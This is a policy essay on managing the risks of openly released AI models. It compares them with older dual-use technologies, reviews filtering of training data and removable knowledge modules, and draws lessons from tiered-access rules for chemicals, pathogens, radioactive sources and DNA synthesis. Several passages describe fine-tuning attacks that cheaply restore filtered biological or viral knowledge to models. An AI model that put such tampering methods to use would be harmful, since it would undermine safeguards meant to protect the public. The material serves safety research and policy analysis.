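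Punishment can't deter people who would attack no matter what happens to them, and it deters others less when the police are unlikely to find them. Suppose a thief expects to gain $100,000 from a crime and has a 10% chance of being caught. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have to be worse for the thief than losing $1 million. If using an untraceable copy of a model reduces the chance of being caught to 1%, the penalty would have to be worse than losing $10 million.

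Punishing a biological attack can't help the people it has already killed, and the anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard punishment can be. The FBI spent almost seven years on the case, and its suspect killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. An engineered outbreak might be even harder to trace, since scientists still disagree about whether covid-19 came from a laboratory.

Governments can also punish preparations, such as acquiring a dangerous germ without permission. This strengthens the approach, but the police must notice the preparations, and a developer has no records of how people use private copies of its model.

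Howard argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Even if he is right, publishing a model is a separate act from developing it, and determines who can use it. The law can also hold more than one party responsible, as it does when it punishes dangerous drivers and requires car makers to fit working brakes. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, proposes a similar division for AI. Model developers would answer for training and release, product companies for the permissions they grant, and users for deliberate misuse. This is a better rule than regulating use alone because it gives developers a reason to be careful before publishing the weights.

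### Printing presses, encryption, guns and uranium

People on both sides compare AI with older technologies. These comparisons are more useful if we ask the same three questions about each technology: how much harm one user can do, whether others can defend themselves, and whether anyone can take it back.

| Technology | Harm one user can do | Defence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Mostly indirect, through what readers do | Replies in print | Authorities can seize some copies |
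| Encryption | Hides crimes, or locks a victim's files | Backups and other detective work | Practically impossible |
| Firearm | Usually a few deaths, sometimes dozens | Partial, through policing | Police can confiscate each gun |
| Nuclear material | Many thousands of deaths, if made into a bomb | Very little | Inspectors can find and remove much of it |
| Downloaded AI model | Depends on the capability | Quick for some software, slow for disease | Practically impossible |

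The printing press is a good comparison for a model that helps people write and learn. Early printers published witch-hunting manuals as well as works of science, but a book could do harm only through willing readers.

Encryption is probably the best precedent for advocates of open AI. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. It had relaxed most of the restrictions by 2000, and encryption now protects online banking and private messages. Officials had tried to control something that anyone could copy, and wide access turned out well. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and one person's encryption doesn't weaken anybody else's. Criminals do use it to lock a hospital's files, but they have to break in first, and an AI model could make breaking in much easier.

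MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, prefers the comparison with guns. He wants the government to ban any model that fails a safety assessment, whether its weights are open or closed. Opponents reply that criminals would download it anyway, which reminds him of the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He answers that gun bans have greatly improved public safety. A ban on a model could likewise apply to the websites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it.

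MacCarthy is right that a law can be useful without stopping every criminal. A ban that made a model harder to find would deter casual misuse. However, a government can reduce the number of guns by collecting and destroying them, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone again. His ban would therefore work much better before a model is published than after, and he acknowledges that it would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

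Nuclear material allows the tightest control of the four, because it is rare, detectable and of little use to ordinary people at home. AI models have none of these features. If a model could help one person kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, it could still be copied like a printed book, and none of these precedents shows how to manage that combination.

One model can resemble several of these technologies, such as a printing press when it drafts an essay and a burglar's tool when it attacks a network. Agreeing on open release would be much easier if developers could remove the second ability and leave the first.

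### Filtering the training data

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. A more durable method is to stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

The researchers made a list of suspicious terms and checked every document in the training data against it. More than 90% of documents passed, and the stricter version of the filter removed the rest, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI model and restored those it classified as harmless. This second check used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

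The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on one form of a test of biological knowledge, which used fairly harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them further on the missing subject, which is called *fine-tuning*. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

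The computing for one such attack would cost less than $100, according to a later paper. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good fine-tuning material may be harder, because the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who lacks expertise might not know what to collect.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested worked when they combined the passages with fine-tuning.

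Later work has made filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject, and the aim was to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing. For filtering whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

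Developers can also push a model away from a subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined this with filtering in a one-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the model's medical knowledge as with filtering alone. That makes the attack considerably harder, but a well-funded group could still carry it out.

Filtering has had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues found that filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A model needs many specific facts to answer questions about virology, but not to be rude.

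### Removable modules

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants versions with different knowledge has to train each one separately, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one training run. The research firm AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, with Anthropic.

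GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to each layer of a model. Each module corresponds to one sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text updates the model's shared weights as usual. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mainly in the module, which the developer can later delete. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules gives 2^4 = 16 versions of the model.

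The researchers first tried this on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language used as a stand-in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. GRAM matched five separately filtered models using a fifth of the computing.

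GRAM reduced useful ability only slightly. On the ordinary stories, the GRAM model did as well as a standard model that had completed 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtering. In a related experiment with up to 20 topics, the figure was about 88%. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports no loss of general performance in the test with real-world subjects.

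GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, a common problem with real text. After deletion, the model was about as good at the removed subjects as a standard model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. This is a clear improvement, but the model still has substantial ability in those subjects. Some of that ability is general skill at predicting scientific prose, so the 60% figure probably overstates how much useful knowledge remains.

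Larger models pose a related difficulty. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that larger ones lost more of their ability in the deleted subject, relative to a standard model of the same size. But they acknowledge that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker.

The tampering test was also much easier to pass than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It allowed about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 as many. The paper says a more determined attacker should be able to recover part of the ability.

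For open release, a developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models and isn't sure that it ever will. Nobody has yet shown that the separation remains after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The LessWrong discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* also raises the worry that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

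### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Most people can use an AI model for years without asking how a virus infects a cell. Facts about viral infection come from a small share of the training text, and a model can write a contract or translate a novel without them.

Finding flaws in software is much closer to ordinary programming, because a good programmer, like an attacker, has to imagine what might break the code. Even if a developer could remove that ability from a model, the model would write worse code and miss its own mistakes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive abilities with their defensive equivalents, such as writing malicious software with building security tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of 113 AI security systems had directly offensive or broadly dual-use abilities.

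GRAM's cybersecurity module does not show that developers can solve this problem. The researchers trained the module on academic papers about cybersecurity and the shared weights on a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the experiment did not measure whether the model also became worse at finding flaws. A model trained on millions of programs may not need the papers to find flaws.

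Developers can still remove the training material most specific to attacks. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another model whose makers excluded exploit collections, malware code and practical guidance for attackers. This may make a model less skilled at turning a flaw into an attack while leaving it able to find the flaw. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely intertwined.

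*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues against weakening models at all. In its tests, smaller or heavily restricted models often wrote insecure code, such as programs that unpacked files without checking them. The result groups small models with restricted ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the insecure code was due to the restrictions. The paper recommends limiting what an AI agent has permission to do instead. That is sensible for a company protecting itself from its own agent, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model decides which permissions it gets.

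### Three cases

A general coding model is the hardest of the three to separate into benign and dangerous abilities. One user could steal records from many hospitals and perhaps disrupt essential services, but defenders can use the same model and can often repair the flaws. Removing exploit collections is worthwhile because most programmers would lose little. A developer can also leave out the special training in finding flaws that Z.AI gave GLM-5.3. Some hacking ability will remain, and outsiders can try to add more. The decision to release the model therefore depends on whether the remaining ability is tolerable, and a short delay to give defenders time to prepare may be worth more than further filtering. Punishing misuse also helps, since many attackers are after money.

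A virology assistant could plan experiments and explain why they fail. One successful misuse could start a pandemic, defence would be slow, and punishment would come too late. Filtering out virology would make the assistant useless to the scientists it was built for. But these scientists are few compared with the users of a coding model, and most belong to institutions that can identify them. A developer could therefore keep the assistant on its own service and publish a general model with virology filtered out. The filter would have to spare ordinary medicine, so that a nurse could still ask about flu symptoms. Independent researchers would lose the most. The presumption in favour of access is weakest here, provided that tests show the assistant would help someone cause an outbreak.

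The benign uses of a protein-design tool look easier to separate from the dangerous ones, because developers can leave viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2, two published biological models, removed many viral sequences this way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in proteins, by training versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data.

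On average, filtering separated the two abilities well, but its effect varied widely between virus families. On non-viral proteins, greater size improved the filtered models' accuracy in predicting the effects of mutations 99% as much as it improved the unfiltered models'. On viral proteins, the figure was only 36%. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none was in the family that includes influenza.

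The separation also didn't last, because further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost of assembling training material might protect a filtered language model, but an attacker would not face that cost here because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

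A filtered protein tool would therefore be fine for someone designing an industrial enzyme, inconvenient for someone designing a vaccine, and only a small obstacle to an attacker who knows how to retrain it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most capable tools or to the data needed to make them dangerous. Controlling the data looks promising because their models needed examples from a particular viral family to perform well on it. Requiring permission for a few sensitive datasets would let biologists keep downloading most protein tools freely, but it wouldn't restrict sequences that are already public.

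## How does the public get tiered access to hazardous materials?

*Tiered access* requires more verification, justification or supervision for more hazardous items or functions, so societies seldom have to choose between free sale and prohibition. In the United States, anyone can buy a smoke detector that contains a speck of radioactive material, but a hospital needs a licence, secure storage and vetted staff for the source in a radiotherapy machine. Requiring permission for a few sensitive biological datasets, while leaving most protein tools free to download, would follow the same pattern.

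### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Some fertilisers and cleaning products contain *explosives precursors*, ordinary chemicals that someone could use to make a bomb. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bans selling the most worrying ones to the general public above a set concentration. Below that concentration, people can buy the same chemicals without a licence.

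Legislators chose the rules for each chemical based on how serious a threat it poses, how much of it people trade, and whether a weaker version could still do its ordinary job while being much less useful for explosives. Where such a version exists, restricting the stronger one has little effect on most householders.

A European Union member country may license private individuals to buy some of the restricted chemicals at higher concentrations, up to a second limit. The EU also stopped allowing these licences for four chemicals because it found no legitimate private use for them at restricted concentrations.

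Officials assess the applicant's need, the storage arrangements, any criminal convictions anywhere in the Union, and whether a weaker product would do. They must refuse the application if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. A licence lasts at most three years, and officials can suspend or revoke it sooner.

The seller checks the customer's identity and licence at each sale and writes the amount on the licence. Farmers and other professional users don't need a licence, but they must identify themselves and their business and state what they want the chemical for. The seller must judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. Sellers keep this information for 18 months.

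Shops and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including sales they refused. They might report a customer who cannot plausibly explain what a product is for. This duty covers more chemicals than the ban does, at almost any concentration, so staff are supposed to watch for suspicious purchases even of products that anyone may buy.

### Cold medicine in American pharmacies

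Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine. Federal law lets Americans buy it without a prescription, but only in limited amounts. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's rule *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) set daily and 30-day limits under an act signed that March.

DEA's *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* (2008) lists the other duties. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The customer shows official photo ID, signs a log, and enters their name, address, and the date and time. The shop adds the product and quantity, and keeps the log for at least two years.

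The scheme relies on the purchase cap, because a family with colds needs far less of the medicine than a laboratory does. Shops don't ask customers why they want it, since almost anyone can truthfully say they have a cold. A paper log in one shop doesn't show what a customer bought in another, so many states have linked the logs electronically, and the system can block a sale at the till. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, but both dropped that requirement in 2022.

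### Dangerous germs and radioactive sources

The American *select agent* programme covers germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Congress first regulated shipments of them in 1996, after a man with white-supremacist links obtained plague bacteria by post. It extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

The federal health and agriculture departments run the programme together. A laboratory has to register, name an official responsible for compliance, and submit safety and security plans. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and some findings, for instance a serious criminal conviction, disqualify a person automatically. Inspectors visit the laboratory and can return without notice. Staff need approval before transferring a select agent to another laboratory, and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. For the most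 dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is trustworthy before granting access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories, according to how badly an unshielded source could injure someone nearby. A Category 1 source, such as the one in some radiotherapy machines, could kill a person who stayed close to it for less than an hour. A Category 5 source is very unlikely to injure anyone permanently. Governments base their own laws on these categories. The United States lets people own smoke detectors without a licence but requires licences for stronger sources. For Categories 1 and 2, it also requires background checks on staff and tracks each source in a national register until disposal.

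Tracking radioactive sources guards against neglect as well as theft. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, opened the source from an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA sequences from commercial suppliers. In 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted them properly (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily around that time.

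Software screens nucleic acid orders for *sequences of concern*, which could help someone build a dangerous germ or toxin, and staff screen the customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that recent policies agree that all customers should prove their identity, but only those who order sequences of concern should have to show that they are legitimate users with a legitimate use for the product.

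On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes this practice a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

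Earlier US rules also tied screening to federal funding, but mostly relied on suppliers' own claims that they complied. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will now test screeners against its standards, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

The policy doesn't bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. An open letter of June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), had called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included former White House officials. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers, but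 neither has become law.

Most other countries have weaker rules or none. Britain's guidance is voluntary but quite demanding. For example, it advises suppliers to ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening, which White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says would also cover benchtop machines. Mehta and Hopkins report that the proposed fines go up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated arguments about genetic modification. France has added synthetic DNA to its list of controlled materials, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the country hasn't told suppliers how to screen orders. An international technical standard has existed since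 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country is obliged to adopt it.

American rules could still reach well beyond the United States, because American buyers make about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. The November policy gives them that incentive only for sales to federally funded customers.

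### The common parts

The five regimes combine much the same parts in different proportions.

| | Explosives precursors (EU) | Pseudoephedrine (US) | Select agents (US) | Radioactive sources (US) | Synthetic DNA (new US policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard classes | Free, licensed, or closed to the public | One class, behind the counter | Two levels | Five categories | Ordinary sequences and sequences of concern |
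| Quantity | Seller writes amounts on the licence | Daily and 30-day caps | Small amounts of some toxins exempt | Category depends on strength | No cap |
| Identity check | Licence or business details | Photo identification | FBI check | Background checks for Categories 1 and 2 | Every customer |
| Stated purpose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for a specific licence | When an order raises concern |
| Records | 18 months | Two years | Three years | National register for Categories 1 and 2 | Eight years |
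| Reports | Suspicious sales and thefts | Police can inspect the log | Theft, loss or release | Theft or loss | Flagged orders |
| Withdrawal of access | Officials revoke the licence | DEA can bar a seller | Officials revoke registration or personal approval | Regulator revokes the licence | Buyer loses federal funding |

Sorting products before checking people helps limit false alarms. Suppose a million people a year want a certain chemical and ten of them plan to build a bomb. A check that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, far too many for the police to investigate properly.

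Now suppose that a weaker version is sold without restrictions, and that it satisfies 99% of the innocent buyers but is useless to the plotters. About 10,000 innocent people and all ten plotters still ask for the strong version. The same check now flags nine plotters and about 100 innocent people. The check is no more accurate, but police can follow up about 109 names.

Selling the public a weaker product only works if it meets ordinary needs but not those of people plotting harm. Pseudoephedrine doesn't meet this condition because illegal laboratories can make methamphetamine from the ordinary medicine, so the United States had to limit how much each person could buy.

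### Do the rules work?

The best-known evidence comes from an earlier stage of the campaign against methamphetamine. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that provided more than half of the precursors used to make the drug in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, examined the effects in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. The study also found no substantial fall in violent or property crime.

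That crackdown targeted wholesalers, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on shoppers. In 2014, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated that restrictions on retail sales had reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but they found no clear effect on how much of the drug people used. Large foreign producers could supply the market instead. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and poisonings.

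Controls on ingredients could work better against a lone bomber than against the drug trade, which earns money every day and so always gives somebody a reason to find a new source. A lone bomber has no such industry behind them, and a delay of a few months may give friends or the police time to notice something. However, a bomber may need to get past the controls only once, whereas a drug laboratory needs a steady supply.

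Evidence on guns suggests that requiring buyers to have a licence can reduce homicides more than background checks at the point of sale. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) compared four American states. They estimated that Connecticut's law requiring a licence to buy a handgun reduced firearm homicides by 28%, and that firearm homicides in Missouri were 47% higher after it repealed a similar law. Laws in Maryland and Pennsylvania that extended background checks without requiring a licence showed no clear benefit. Licence applicants usually have to apply to the authorities in person and wait, which may deter impulsive buyers and people buying for someone else. Four states are a small sample, and other changes in Missouri could explain part of the increase there.

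The European Union found that its 2013 rules had helped to reduce the threat from explosives but had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". Legislators responded with stricter rules in 2019.

Bombings are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of the newer rules quickly. If a country averages two bomb attacks a year and a new rule halves that average, there is still a 26% chance of two or more attacks in the following year. If the rule does nothing, there is a 41% chance of one or none. A single year's count is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule works. Evaluators can count refused sales and suspicious transactions more easily, but many of the people involved will have been harmless.

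The American policy on synthetic DNA is too new to have results. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biosecurity specialists cautiously approve of it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals.

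### A farm in Norway

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had rented a farm and registered an agricultural business, so his large order of fertiliser looked normal. He had also acquired his guns legally.

Norway's commission of inquiry found in 2012 that the customs service had sent the security police a list of people who had bought chemicals from abroad. Breivik was on the list, but nobody followed up his name before the attack. The commission thought the security police could have learned of him earlier, but did not conclude that they could have prevented the attack.

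Current European rules would make such a purchase somewhat riskier, because the seller of a restricted product must ask what it is for and record the answer. But a farmer can easily justify buying fertiliser, and the 2019 regulation deliberately counts part-time farmers as professional users, whatever the size of their land. Legislators could exclude small or newly registered farms, but almost everyone they excluded would be a genuine farmer. Following up reports properly would burden far fewer people.

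Licensing can fail when officials check an applicant's documents but not the business behind them. In 2007, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained a real licence for radioactive materials for a company that did not exist. In response, the regulator began visiting unfamiliar applicants before issuing licences. Even careful vetting cannot exclude someone who becomes a threat later. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks, for example, had worked legitimately with anthrax for years.

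### Who pays, and who decides?

After the United States put controls on pseudoephedrine, manufacturers switched many of their cold medicines to phenylephrine to keep them on open shelves. In 2023 a panel of government advisers voted 16 to 0 that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not work as a decongestant. Americans with colds who wanted to avoid the counter and the log had therefore often been buying a drug with no benefit.

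Hobbyists lose the most under the European rules. An amateur chemist who needs a restricted product can apply for a licence in some countries but cannot legally buy it in others, because each government decides whether to issue licences. Licence fees may not exceed the cost of processing the application. Farmers keep their access but have to give their details and explain what they are buying. Both groups also give up some privacy, because police and inspectors can ask to see the sellers' records.

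Researchers can face much larger costs. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the select agent rules tightened. A surge of public money helped bring more scientists into the field, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before. Some of that increase may have come from new buildings and harder projects rather than the rules.

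Screening an order of DNA is much cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per order for checking that a customer is legitimate, though it also calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. Large suppliers can afford this more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules written around the big companies could entrench them. They suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would let small suppliers comply without building their own systems. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom 王 also quotes, expects the new policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers.

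Different bodies set the tiers in each case. Europe's elected legislators and national governments agreed on the explosives rules, but the European Commission can change concentration limits and add chemicals to the reporting list after consulting experts, because criminals can change their methods faster than legislators can change the law. The American health and agriculture departments review the list of select agents at least every two years and invite public comment. NIST will decide which DNA sequences count as dangerous, but the White House has made that work depend on available funding, and a later administration could rewrite the policy. Congress itself set the limits on pseudoephedrine, and the DEA (2020) took 14 years to finalize its interim rule, which was in force throughout.

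People who lose access can usually challenge the decision. Every European country that issues licences must name a body to hear appeals. An American scientist who fails the FBI's check can ask the department that runs the programme for a review, and then go to court. A pharmacy customer who reaches the monthly limit has no similar recourse, but needs it less, because the limit is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on a judgment of the customer's character or motives.

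## Can AI access be tiered in the same way?

A shop that sells a restricted chemical can't see what the customer does with it afterwards, but an AI developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022) called this *structured access*, in which developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of distributing it. This requires the developer to restrict what people can do with the system and to stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying it or taking it apart. Cloud services meet both requirements much better than software on a user's own computer, and downloadable weights don't meet the second at all.

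In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for other ways to get the benefits of open release when a model is too dangerous to publish. For example, a developer might release it in stages or give outside researchers more access than ordinary customers. This could provide much of the scrutiny people want from open models, but it would not give a hospital a copy that no company or government can switch off.

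### From chemicals to models

Most parts of a materials regime have a counterpart for hosted models, but few have one for weights that people have already downloaded.

| Materials | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard class | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | The same tests, useful only before release |
| Weaker product for the public | Filters, or a service that returns only safe results | Users can remove the filters |
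| Quantity cap | Limits on users or usage | None |
| Identity check | Photo ID or business registration | At the first download only |
| Sales log | Record of requests and answers | None |
| Licence for a stated purpose | Approved uses, with monitoring | Terms that nobody can monitor |
| Withdrawal | Developer closes the account | Impossible |

OpenAI's hazard classes for hacking include "High" and "Critical". The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after tests found critical hacking abilities. These classes are less dependable than the categories for radioactive sources, because any competent laboratory can measure a source's strength. A model's score depends on the tools and computing power that testers give it, and on whether they set up the test correctly, as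 Japan's AI Safety Institute discovered with GLM-5.3. If someone finds a way to make a hosted model more capable than its score suggested, its developer can tighten the rules.

Quantity caps work poorly for AI access. A methamphetamine laboratory needs a lot of cold medicine, but an attacker may need to use a model very little. A software company could easily spend as much checking its own code as Epoch AI spent on each attack on Firefox, so a cap low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the company from checking its code.

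Monitoring works better for AI than for materials. A pharmacy's log shows who bought a decongestant but not what they did with it, whereas a developer's records show how people used the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

Customers with confidential information dislike this. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where software checks them and the customer's staff normally do any human review. This would give a hospital less reason to want its own copy of a model. It should also help catch a stolen account or a rogue employee, but it would be less reliable if the organisation's managers were involved.

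### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first vetted-access scheme for Mythos had no public application process like the one for a chemical licence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

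In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An official who licenses explosives precursors considers how much harm the applicant might do, while Anthropic mainly considered how much harm other people could do through the applicant's software. It also required new members to meet security standards.

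Members found 10,000 serious flaws, which suggests that access was valuable. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions may not have contained the same number of flaws.

Repairs came more slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) describes a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

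More people searching for flaws would therefore have done little for these volunteers at the time. But many companies outside Glasswing that repair their own code could presumably have made good use of Mythos. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker, generally available model.

Critics also said the scheme left smaller organisations exposed, because members at first had to keep what they found confidential. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic later let members share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Anthropic forecast that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, roughly one in a thousand of that number at most.

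### Licensed hacking

Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up schemes that look much more like licensing. Anyone who meets the published conditions can apply, and riskier work requires a higher tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Building exploits and staging authorised attacks |
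| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models with fewer filters on defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained specifically for security work |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo ID and may require a live selfie. A small testing firm that lacks a recognised accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier if its registration is at least a year old, it employs two certified testers and it can document recent work. Such a firm is harder to fake than the farm that Breivik registered, although a patient criminal could build one or get a job at a real one. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. Every tier prohibits extortion,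 damage in the physical world and several other uses.

OpenAI set out to grant access without favouritism. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and described plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. An outside firm, Persona, checks a photo of the applicant's ID, according to Willison (2026). Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

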